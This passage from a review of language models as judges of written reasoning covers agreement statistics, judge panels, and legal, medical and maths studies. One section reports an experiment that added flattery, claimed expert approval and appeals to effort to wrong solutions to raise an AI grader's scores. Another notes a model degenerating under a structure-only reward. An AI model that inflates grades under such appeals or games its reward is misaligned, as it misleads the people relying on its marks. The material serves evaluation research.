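TRACE's rules can also penalise writers for expressing uncertainty. A plain claim gets full marks for state validity, but a claim with a qualifier gets half, so adding "probably" can lower the score even when the evidence is uncertain. The US intelligence agencies' standards, by contrast, require analysts to express uncertainty. The labelling model was best at finding qualifiers and worst at finding warrants, the links that matter most to whether an argument works. Judged against labels from three researchers, its accuracy was 0.82 for qualifiers and 0.55 for warrants, where 1 is perfect.

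TRACE's developers acknowledge that it measures the structure of reasoning, not its correctness, and their training experiments show the difference. When TRACE was the only reward, a model's reasoning shrank to a single claim with very little evidence. When they rewarded length as well, the model wrote well-structured reasoning that was irrelevant to the question. TRACE helped only when they also rewarded correct answers. Rewarding all three improved results on school maths problems more than rewarding only correctness and length.

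RAND measured how close scores came to experts' marks, while TRACE mainly measured how well scores predicted correct answers, so neither study refutes the other. RAND's results favour one overall rubric when a capable model gives a single mark. Separate criteria still help show where an argument is weak, and a checklist makes sense when experts can list in advance what a good answer must contain.

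### Training a scorer on ratings

Developers can also train a model to reproduce existing ratings, as researchers have done with expert ratings of conceptual arguments. The scorer can learn standards that are hard to write into a rubric, but also the raters' mistakes and any feature of the texts that happens to correlate with high marks. The word-counting regression in the last section did well on familiar problems partly by relying on such features.

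Training a model to grade cannot easily make up for a weak base model. Prometheus 2, which was trained specifically for grading, had an error of 0.286 on RAND's essays, more than twice that of any of the five general models using the same rubric. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to its older, weaker base model. Training data rated by other models costs less than data rated by experts, but it passes on those models' errors. TRACE's labelling model, for example, was trained on about 100,000 sentences labelled by GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

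### Why a panel of scorers adds less than it seems

Averaging several human raters' marks made the intelligence rubric much more reliable, so an obvious remedy for one model's mistakes is to average the scores of several models. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If *n* scorers have errors of equal variance, and every pair of them has an error correlation of *r*, their average keeps this share of a single scorer's error variance:

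r + (1 − r) / n

With five scorers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the share of a single scorer's error variance that remains after averaging is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68. With five independent scorers, it would be 0.20. Adding more scorers with the same correlation could never bring the share below 0.6. The inverse of the share is the number of independent scorers that would do as well as the panel, here 1/0.68, or about 1.5. If every scorer is too lenient by the same amount, averaging does not reduce that error.

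In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar 130 language models' mistakes are. The raw rate of agreement would have been misleading, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The researchers therefore measured agreement beyond chance and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They compared models of similar ability from different developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

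They also found that models used as judges favoured models like themselves. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers without an answer key. Answers from models more similar to the judge got higher scores, even after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, with 51% correct compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model. This correlation does not prove that similarity caused the higher scores. If it did, a scorer could favour people who had worked with a model similar to it.

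More recent studies have measured how much independent evidence a panel provides. Kohli had nine models from seven families answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though nobody would know in advance which judge was best.

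In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported an even higher correlation among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose between two responses on 400 pairs with known preferences, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single judge. Ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges but were much less accurate. On this dataset, judges that used the same model with different prompts had less correlated errors than judges that used different models, but the reverse was true on another dataset.

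Combining six leading models with five weaker ones raised the panel's value to that of 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was the most accurate. Diversity helps only if the added judges are good enough, and checking this requires a set of expert-judged examples.

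Treating every vote as separate evidence can also make a chance difference look real. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether the ten open judges preferred one side. In up to 28% of these sets, the preference was statistically significant if each vote counted separately but not if each pair counted once.

None of these three studies used experts' ratings of long arguments, so the correlations could be higher or lower for such arguments. Anyone who uses a panel to score them can measure the correlation by comparing each scorer's errors on the same expert-rated texts.

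### What a written justification reveals

Scorers often explain their marks, but the explanation is text generated by the same model and may not give the actual reason for the mark. If the model writes the mark first, the explanation cannot have affected it. If the explanation comes first, it can affect the mark, but so can everything else in the prompt. For example, a scorer that favours long essays might give one a 5 and a shorter essay with the same reasoning a 3, yet explain the 5 by calling the longer essay "thorough and well supported", without mentioning its length.

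Claude Opus 4's response to the failed is/ought critique shows how convincing a bad justification can look. The model went through the rubric one dimension at a time and justified its mistaken strength score by calling the argument a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues found that showing models worked examples could make them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures. But in their 2025 tests, models that reasoned at length before answering did not usually rate critiques better than those that did not.

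An expert may still find a mistake in a justification by checking its claims against the text. To find out what affects the score, researchers have to change one thing at a time. They can lengthen an essay without changing its reasoning, or reverse a crucial step without changing its style, and see whether the score changes.

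## How closely automated scores match expert judgements

Automated scores agree closely with experts' marks in some published comparisons and hardly at all in others. This variation is partly due to real differences between automated scorers, but it also depends on which statistic researchers choose and how well the experts agree among themselves.

### What the statistics measure

A correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. It is 1 when one set predicts the other exactly and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Pearson's version uses the marks themselves, while Spearman's uses only their order. Neither measures leniency. In the Polish appeal-board exam that Karp and colleagues studied, the examining committee gave three model-written judgments 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100. The automated judge gave them 88, 90 and 85. The two sets have a correlation of about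 0.80, because both put the same judgment last, but the automated marks were 51 to 77 points too high. The pass mark was 50, so the automated judge would have passed all three judgments that the committee failed.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who sort texts into categories. It measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

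Suppose two markers each pass 90 of 100 essays and agree on 90 of their decisions. If they had passed essays at random at that rate, they would still have agreed 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, a much weaker result than "90% agreement" suggests.

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and can treat a large gap between marks as worse than a small one:

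α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when all raters agree on the mark for every text. It is 0 when their marks for the same text differ as much as marks picked at random from all the texts, and negative when they differ more. If almost every text deserves the same mark, chance agreement is very high, so kappa and alpha can both be low even when raters nearly always agree.

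These numbers mean little unless we know how closely the experts agree with each other. Suppose two experts' marks correlate at 0.64 and their errors are independent and equally large. A perfect scorer would then correlate with either expert at only 0.80, the square root of 0.64, because of the expert's own errors. A scorer that correlates with an expert at 0.64 agrees with that expert as well as a second expert would. The same 0.64 would be a poor result in a field where experts correlate with each other at 0.95.

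### Conceptual arguments

In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested about 40 models on the LMCA dataset of rated critiques. One of their measures compares how a model and Emery Cooper, the main rater, order each pair of critiques of the same position. The model gets no penalty if its order matches hers. If it reverses the order, the penalty is the gap between her two overall marks, so reversing critiques she marked 0.9 and 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.7, while reversing critiques she marked 0.50 and 0.45 adds only 0.05.

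Random ordering gave an average loss of 0.173 over 856 pairs. GPT-5, the best model, had a loss of 0.080, a little less than half that of random ordering. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of 0.146, only about 16% lower than random ordering. Newer models and larger models from the same company generally did better, although the researchers had worried that newer models might be worse judges because developers train them to please users and perhaps to avoid questioning accepted ideas.

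A second measure averages the distance between the model's marks and the experts' across all the rubric's dimensions, and it can favour a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked critiques better than GPT-5 nano (a loss of 0.118 against 0.152), but its marks were further from the experts' (0.375 against 0.312). Gemini 2.5 Flash would therefore be better for screening, and GPT-5 nano for assigning marks, unless someone recalibrated Gemini 2.5 Flash.

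Agreement also depends on which score researchers compare. One critique in the dataset disputes the claim that approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of, frees voters from thinking strategically. Four experts scored the critique's strength at 0.55, 0.63, 0.67 and 0.94, but their overall scores all lay between 0.27 and 0.35. An automated scorer that rated its strength at 0.6 would be close to three experts and far from the fourth, even though all four gave the critique similar overall scores.

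The dataset is harder than a random collection of critiques because Cooper and colleagues had models write many critiques, had their best automated judges rate them, and selected some on which those judges disagreed. The results may therefore understate how well models would do on ordinary arguments. The writing-style cues in the dataset, however, may cause the results to overstate it.

#### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

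More recent results come from the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched in August 2026. It combines three tests. LMCA (60% of the weight) is the only one that measures how well a model judges arguments. ACCoRD (20%) checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent. For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench (20%) has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about agents who face copies or predictions of themselves.

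On 10 August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100, give or take 2.1. The researchers put the ceiling at about 91, because they expect even an ideal judge to score only 85 on LMCA:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

The index is therefore weaker evidence about automated scoring than its headline figure suggests. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so Opus 5's LMCA score must have been at least 56, a correlation of 0.56 with the experts. Its actual score was probably higher, since the best models were also well short of perfect on ACCoRD. But Cooper and colleagues describe the best LMCA score as well below 85.

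Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Extending the line, the researchers loosely estimate that models will start to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. A company's best general model is not always its best judge. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lead their companies' models on many other benchmarks, but each scored lower on the index than another model from the same company.

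Cooper and colleagues also make the scorer's task easier by giving a model the rubric and three critiques of a position with their expert ratings, then asking it to rate a new critique of the same position. They report that the model's ratings are fairly accurate. This method would suit an exam or a grant round, where experts can mark a few answers to each question before a program marks the rest.

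### Law

#### The Polish appeal board

The Polish judge's scores exceeded the committee's almost entirely on legal substance. Its total for GPT-4.1's script was 51 points higher, and 50 of those points came from two criteria, the use of legal provisions and the analysis of the facts. For legal provisions, the committee gave each of the three scripts 0 out of 30, while the judge gave each 28. On style and language, worth only 10 points, their scores differed by at most one point for two of the scripts.

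The judge was GPT-4o, given the official criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case. It had no general difficulty with legal documents, since it correctly answered 97.7% of yes-or-no questions about formalities in 101 other cases, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal. But it missed that one script cited irrelevant rulings and addressed a problem that was not in the case. The exam provides only three scripts, all written by models, and GPT-4o was already an old model in 2025. It also did poorly on LMCA, which suggests that a better judge might have done less badly on the exam.

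#### The European Court of Human Rights

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested newer automated judges on recent cases about freedom of expression. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of each case and had it argue whether the state had violated the applicant's rights, using three different prompts. One prompt gave little guidance, one set out the Court's four-step test as a legal expert described it, and one told the model to work out the test from the Court's official guide. The four steps are to decide whether the state interfered with free expression, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was proportionate.

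Three senior law students marked 60 of these assessments, covering 22 cases, against the Court's own reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro marked assessments under the same instructions.

The judges matched the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether each step was present. A program that always answered "present" would have done about as well, because GPT-5.4 almost never left a step out. The students agreed with each other 97% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14 because chance alone would have produced agreement of about 96%.

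The harder question was how thoroughly the assessment dealt with each step, on a scale from 1 to 5. The three AI judges agreed with each other far more (an alpha of 0.41) than the three students did (0.09). But each judge's marks correlated only weakly with the students' average, with rank correlations of 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. On conciseness, the judges agreed with each other about as little as the students did (alphas of 0.08 and 0.11).

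The low correlations are partly due to the low reliability of the students' marks. If an alpha of 0.09 is the reliability of one student's marks, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge could expect a correlation of only about 0.48 with that average. On this rough estimate, GPT-5.5 reached about two thirds of the maximum and Claude Opus 4.7 about a third. The study therefore shows less about the judges' validity than its conclusion implies. Most of the assessments deserved similar marks, so neither people nor models could rank them reliably.

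Average scores gave a clearer result. The students and the judges both ranked the expert's prompt first, the official guide second and the minimal prompt last. The gap between the best and worst prompts was 0.50 points in the students' scores and 0.52 in the judges'.

The judges were less good at finding the weakest part of an assessment. The students saw the most serious problems in the proportionality step under all three prompts, but under two of them the judges gave their lowest marks to the legitimate-aims step. Proportionality often depends on practical knowledge that the case file does not spell out. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, about printouts sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this point under both prompts the researchers examined, and its proportionality analysis scored only 2.

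Raina and colleagues also found almost no correlation between better reasoning and correct predictions of the Court's ruling (r = 0.08). Thoroughness averaged 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. The Court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have been right as often as GPT-5.4 was with either of the two fuller prompts. A correct prediction was therefore weak evidence of good reasoning, and researchers could not have used the rulings in place of the students' marks.

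#### The Thai bar exam

A study of the Thai bar exam shows why measured agreement among experts can be low. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), 42 law students and practitioners and eight models answered three essay questions. Three qualified examiners marked the same 15 answers, which came from four people and one model. The examiners did not know that one candidate was a model. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also marked these answers, using the same questions, official marking rules and reference answers.

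The examiners' alpha was 0.36 and the models' was 0.77. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few answers, and the 95% interval for the examiners runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The difference came almost entirely from one question, about company directors' authority and outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. On the other two questions, the examiners and the models each had an alpha of 0.75.

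Three answers to the difficult question reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides it. Under the marking rules, a correct conclusion gets 0 or 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, and 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good. The rules do not specify how serious it is to leave out the decisive section. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. The three models gave them between 5.5 and 7. Every model mentioned the missing section in its explanation, so the disagreement was about how much the omission mattered.

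Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 23 more models mark the same answers. Of the 26 models, 22 gave the disputed answers average marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Three fell in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came close to the strict examiner. The researchers conclude that models reproduce the majority's reading and miss a legitimate minority one. But they generously count an average of 5 as near the lenient examiners' range of 6 to 8. The three main models mostly described the reasoning as acceptable, which falls between the two sides' verdicts.

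Averaging the examiners' marks hides this disagreement and can make a scorer look more accurate than it is. For one answer, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3. All three models came within 0.7 points of that average, although no examiner gave a mark close to it. Over all 15 answers, the models' average mark correlates at about 0.78 with the examiners' average and differs from it by 0.8 points out of 10. These are good results, but some of the agreement is with averages that don't reflect any examiner's judgement.

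### Medicine

In the Rwandan study, Rutunda and colleagues recruited six senior doctors to rate a random sample of answers to health workers' questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. The doctors scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information and understanding of the local context.

Williams and colleagues counted an automated judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected mark was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 passed on four criteria, Google's medical model MedGemma on three and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on none. The test compares only how leniently the judges mark on average, so a judge that gave every answer the clinicians' average mark would pass without telling good answers from bad ones, and a judge that ranked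 the answers perfectly but always marked half a point low would fail.

Kappa compares marks for the same answers, so it better shows whether the judges and clinicians agreed about individual answers. It averaged 0.53 between two automated judges, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. A judge therefore agreed with a clinician about two thirds as well as another clinician did. The judges were more consistent than the clinicians by kappa, but not by alpha, which is calculated for each group as a whole. Alpha was 0.55 for the clinicians and 0.50 for the judges, because one or two judges marked very differently from the rest.

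Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of giving a higher mark were nearly six times the clinicians' odds, while GPT-5's were only a third of the clinicians' odds. An equally weighted average of all five judges matched the clinicians on just one criterion. Choosing weights to fit the clinicians' marks raised that to five, only one more than Claude Opus 4.1 matched alone.

All the automated judges failed on demographic bias. They gave virtually every answer a perfect mark, while the clinicians saw potential bias in some, so combining the judges did not help. But some of the gap between judges and clinicians may come from the clinicians, who are not neutral either. Their odds of giving a higher mark were 2.65 times as great when a person had written the answer, and this preference for human answers was stronger than any model's preference for AI-written ones.

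Good agreement with clinicians in one language did not guarantee good agreement in another. The gap between MedGemma's scores and the clinicians' was 0.24 points wider in Kinyarwanda than in English. It was also wider for GPT-5, by 0.12 points, and for Claude Opus 4.1, by 0.05, but it was 0.13 points narrower for GPT-OSS.

Other medical studies report better results. Williams and colleagues contrast theirs with OpenAI's HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 matched medical experts on all 34 criteria that its developers checked. HealthBench's clinicians wrote separate yes-or-no requirements for each case, such as naming a particular medicine and its dose, which left much less to interpretation. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) found that a structured judge closely reproduced physicians' classifications of answers to patients' questions about medical procedures. It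 recommends using such judges to screen large numbers of conversations and pass uncertain or risky ones to a clinician, but does not claim that they are equivalent to physicians.

### The results side by side

The table gives the closest like-for-like comparison the studies allow. The statistics differ between rows, so each scorer's result is meaningful only when compared with the experts' agreement in the same row.

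| Study | Work judged | Scorers | Agreement among experts | Scorers compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, August 2026 | 1,461 critiques of conceptual positions | Claude Opus 5 | Estimated ceiling: correlation of 0.85 | Correlation of at least 0.56 |
| Karp and colleagues | 3 model-written judgments | GPT-4o | Not reported; one committee mark | 51 to 77 points too high out of 100 |
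| Raina and colleagues | 60 model-written legal assessments | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Alpha of 0.09 on thoroughness | Rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 15 bar-exam answers, 12 by people | Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro | Alpha of 0.36 | Correlation of 0.78 between the averages |
| Williams and colleagues | Answers by clinicians and models to health workers' questions | Five models from 2025 | Average kappa of 0.32 | Average kappa of 0.22; best model equivalent on 4 of 11 criteria |

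Very few of these texts are AI-assisted reasoning in the strict sense. A person or a model wrote most of them alone, and only the LMCA dataset includes some that people wrote with a model's help. A scorer that does well on human-written text and on model-written text could still do worse on text that a person and a model wrote together.

### Leniency and compression

Automated scorers are often too lenient, but far from always. GPT-4o in Poland and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Rwanda scored much too generously, whereas GPT-5 scored harshly. In the European Court study, Claude Opus 4.7 scored conciseness half a point lower than the students did, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored it almost half a point higher, and GPT-5.5 matched the students almost exactly. Each model seems to have its own bias, which may change with the criterion. If the bias is stable, a few dozen expert-marked examples are enough to estimate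 and subtract it.

Compression, where a scorer uses too little of the scale, is harder to correct. The Polish committee's marks spanned 29 points, while GPT-4o's spanned 5. Stretching GPT-4o's marks to fit the committee's range would also magnify small errors, and it had put the top two scripts in the wrong order. Its marks bunched near the top of the scale, as did the Rwandan judges' marks for demographic bias.

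The evidence that automated scorers compress marks towards the middle is weaker. The Thai models gave middling marks to the three disputed answers, but over all 15 answers their marks were about as spread out as those of the two more lenient examiners. In the European Court study, it was the students who used less of the scale. Compression may be mainly a fault of older models or of particular criteria, though these studies are too small to settle this.

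Scorers also tend to be better at detecting whether something is present than at judging how good it is. GPT-4o could find facts in a case file but could not tell that the legal reasoning was worthless. The HealthBench judge did well with specific yes-or-no requirements, while the Rwandan judges struggled to apply broad criteria on a five-point scale. The Thai models all spotted the missing section but still had to judge how important it was.

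### How much newer models change the picture

The worst result in the table comes from the oldest scorer, and the automated judges in the Rwandan study all date from 2025, so current models may not share those faults to the same degree. LMCA is the only one of these tests that researchers have run on successive generations of models, and the models have improved steadily. The European Court and Thai studies used models from 2026, and neither found inflation of marks comparable to GPT-4o's.

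Better models will not remove every disagreement, however. Among the 26 Thai judges, larger or more expensive models came no closer to the strict examiner's reading. The marking rules did not specify how many marks to deduct for a missing citation, and a more capable model cannot settle that from the rules alone. The examiners would have to decide on the deduction and write it into the rubric before human or automated judges could apply it consistently.

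## When scorers reward persuasive presentation

The word-counting regression described earlier tracked human judgements on familiar problems by detecting writing habits that usually accompany good reasoning. Any scorer that relies on presentation can fail when those habits no longer accompany good reasoning.

Suppose that 50 of 100 essays are well reasoned, and that 40 of those 50 are polished, compared with only 10 of the 50 badly reasoned ones. A scorer that passes every polished essay and fails the rest is right about 80 of the 100. If every author then has a chatbot polish the prose without changing the argument, the scorer passes all 100 essays and is right about only 50. The scorer and the reasoning haven't changed, but polish no longer distinguishes good reasoning from bad. A researcher who had validated the scorer on the first set of essays would not have known from those results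 that its accuracy would fall.

When a scorer overrates a flawed argument, it may have missed the flaw, or found it and given it too little weight. A scorer that misses flaws needs more ability or a reference answer, while one that underweights them needs clearer rules about how much each flaw should lower the score. In an example from automated code review, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave four points out of five to code with faulty error handling and praised the error handling as defensive. The paper calls this "not inattention but misvaluation" and argues that telling a judge to be more attentive does not help.

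Researchers can test whether a judge catches errors by planting a known error in one of two answers and reading the judge's explanation. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a second model checks whether the explanation identifies the planted error. An explanation gets no credit if it only calls the other answer more accurate or identifies a different error. This check can expose a judge that picked the right answer without finding the error in the other one.

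### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive language to maths solutions without changing the reasoning. They chose maths because a persuasive remark cannot make a wrong solution right. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, ranging from simple arithmetic to university-level statistics. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation, and people checked that each solution had a coherent line of reasoning. Fourteen language models then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without the persuasive language, which contained no mathematics.

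Hwang and colleagues tried seven kinds of appeal. The table shows the results for the four judges they discuss most: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Qwen 2.5 models. Each appeal has 24 cases, one for each judge on each of six benchmarks. Hwang and colleagues averaged only the cases in which the score rose, but the last column averages all 24 changes they report.

| Appeal | Cases in which the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all cases |
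|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the grader's past marks | 22 | 3.6% | +3.2% |
| Fair return for the writer's effort | 23 | 2.3% | +2.2% |
| The grader's identity as a logical model | 20 | 2.3% | +1.8% |
| Approval by an expert | 18 | 2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority support | 11 | 1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | 0.9% | −1.0% |

Two of the seven appeals therefore lowered scores on average, and the strongest one added only about 0.12 points on the five-point scale. The largest rise for any of these four judges was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo marked competition problems. GPT-4o was the most resistant, with the appeals raising its scores in only 14 of 42 cases and lowering them by 0.7% on average. Claims of majority support lowered its scores by about 4.5%. The researchers still count GPT-4o as vulnerable, because appeals to the writer's effort raised its scores on five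 of the six benchmarks.

Even without the rhetoric, the judges gave wrong solutions average marks of about 2.5 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the judge and the benchmark. GPT-3.5 Turbo's marks were on average 1.1 points higher than GPT-4o's, a difference about nine times as large as the effect of the strongest appeal. The instructions partly explain why wrong solutions got this much credit. They asked for a single score covering correctness, clarity, completeness and precision, so a clear but wrong solution deserved some marks.

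Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not much safer, but only some of their results support this. The appeals raised scores more often when the scorer was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than when it was the 8-billion-parameter version. But in the Qwen 2.5 family, a claim of expert approval raised the scores given by the smallest model by an average of 8.6%, and those given by the largest by only 0.9%.

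The researchers ran their follow-up tests on a single judge, Qwen 2.5 14B. Combining two appeals raised its scores by up to 10.6%. In side-by-side comparisons, adding an appeal to one solution raised that solution's share of wins from 36% to between 40% and 42% for five of the six appeals with reported figures, mostly by breaking ties. The researchers also tried two countermeasures on one benchmark. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals but not those to effort or identity. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make the appeals more effective, because it used the persuasive claims in its justification.

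All 14 judges are now old, and newer ones may react differently, but the experiment shows that irrelevant sentences can move a score in either direction.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) tests whether a small amount of expert rating can make a model a better judge of conceptual arguments, which have no answer key. The researchers used critiques from LMCA, the dataset that contains the two is/ought critiques, and the open model Qwen 3.6-27B. They asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9 and calculated its expected score from the probabilities it assigned to the ten digits.

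They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the experts' ratings. The target for each critique was a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. This penalised small errors less than large ones and stopped the model from reaching a middling score by splitting its probability between the two ends of the scale.

The model improved mostly in how it treated bad critiques. The researchers took one set of critiques that they had kept out of training and picked out those that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

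| Critiques with an expert rating of 0.1 or lower | Written by models | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of critiques | 58 | 42 |
| Untrained model's average score | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Untrained model scored 0.9 or above | 29% | 10% |
| Trained model scored 0.9 or above | 0% | 0% |

The untrained model gave top marks to about 17 worthless critiques by models and four by people. The fluency and confidence of model-written text may have misled it. But automated judges were also used to select the dataset's model-written critiques, which favoured bad critiques that such judges overrate and may explain part of the difference. The researchers consider this selection fairly weak, since nobody chose the critiques to fool this particular model.

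The untrained model also overrated bad critiques written by people, giving them an average score of 0.62 when the expert gave 0.1 or less. The 0.10 gap between its scores for human-written and machine-written critiques is small compared with how much it overrated both, so a bias toward machine-written prose cannot be the main problem.

The trained model might have learned only to mark down a style that often accompanies bad critiques. To test this, the researchers had both the trained and untrained models score rewritten versions of critiques that the trained model had not seen in training. The trained model kept its advantage, and both models gave the rewritten critiques almost the same scores as the originals. The undeserved marks therefore did not come from the exact wording. But a rewritten critique can keep the original's length, confidence and order of points, and the researchers accept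 that the model may rely on cues that survive rewriting.

The results were less clear for Mandarin translations. The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and in two of the five the trained model did worse on the translations than the untrained one. This may be because they stopped training too early. When they quadrupled the training time for one split, the model's ranking error (the last section's penalty for putting two critiques in the wrong order) on Mandarin critiques fell to 0.055, from 0.098 before any training.

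In the main experiment, training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, which remained the better judge. In a small preliminary test, Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.050 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.100 for the untrained Qwen. The longer training run brought Qwen's error on English critiques down to 0.053, but this was measured on a different set of critiques, so it is unclear whether Qwen had caught up. Training on a few hundred rated critiques was still enough to stop Qwen, a mid-sized model, from giving its highest marks to worthless arguments.

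### Errors that judges find and forgive

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that automated scorers made their worst mistakes on work written by students rather than by language models, which suggests that fluent machine prose does not always win undeserved marks. The study collected 224 solutions that secondary-school students had written in real exams, 16 for each of 14 problems, and had language models of varying ability write another 224 solutions to the same problems in the role of a student. Human experts marked both sets against step-by-step rubrics. Four models then marked them using the rubrics and reference solutions.

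The table gives the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the judge's marks and the experts'. Squaring makes large mistakes count heavily. The table also gives the share of solutions on which the judge's mark differed from the experts' by at least two points.

| Judge | Squared error, students | Squared error, models | Two or more points out, students | Two or more points out, models |
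|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 | 29% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 41% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 49% | 43% |

Every judge did worse on the students' work, although DeepSeek-V3.2 did badly on both. Humans could mark the students' solutions fairly consistently. When a second human marked 50 of them without seeing the first marks, the two markers agreed exactly on 82% and were never two points apart. No model matched the experts' marks exactly on more than 38%.

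Mao and colleagues then looked at 64 student solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by at least two points. In 26, the disagreement was about how severely to penalize a mistake, while 20 involved gaps in the logic and 18 involved missing steps or unusual layout.

In one solution, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*, so every later step dealt with the wrong function. The experts gave the solution 2 points out of 14. Gemini labelled the mistake a major error but awarded 11 points, because it gave credit for later steps that would have been sound if the function had been right.

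Another student had to show that a sequence was geometric, meaning that each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The student checked only the first three terms, and later added up a series incorrectly. Gemini pointed out both faults but deducted only one point for the missing proof and gave 10 points out of 14. The experts gave 5. Gemini needed a stricter rule for how many points to deduct, since detecting mistakes better would not have changed either mark.

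In a third case, Gemini gave full marks to a solution that reached the right area for a triangle without showing how. Its comments included the fact that the student had not written out the algebra, but it graded the solution as if the student had done it. The experts graded only the written work and gave it 9 out of 14.

These scores were too generous, but untidy presentation might also have caused some of the scoring errors on the students' work. Mao and colleagues tested this by taking 72 solutions with large scoring errors and rewriting them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. The judge was still off by at least two points on 89% of them. Some of the improvement on the other 11% was probably chance, because cases chosen for their large errors tend to have smaller ones when scored again. Presentation therefore explains little of the gap.

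The researchers' explanation is that students make more varied mistakes than models do. They split the faulty passages into steps and measured how well a small language model could predict each one. On average, it gave the most likely part of the next step a probability of 0.11 for students and 0.33 for models. A judge may find it easier to assess the kinds of mistakes it could make itself. Changing the instructions did not help much. When the researchers asked Gemini to verify its work first, its share of large errors rose from 29% to 35%.

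Some scorers are instead too harsh. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models that marked work against rubrics graded it lower than human raters did. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including an overly literal reading of the rubric and a tendency to avoid the top grades.

### Length

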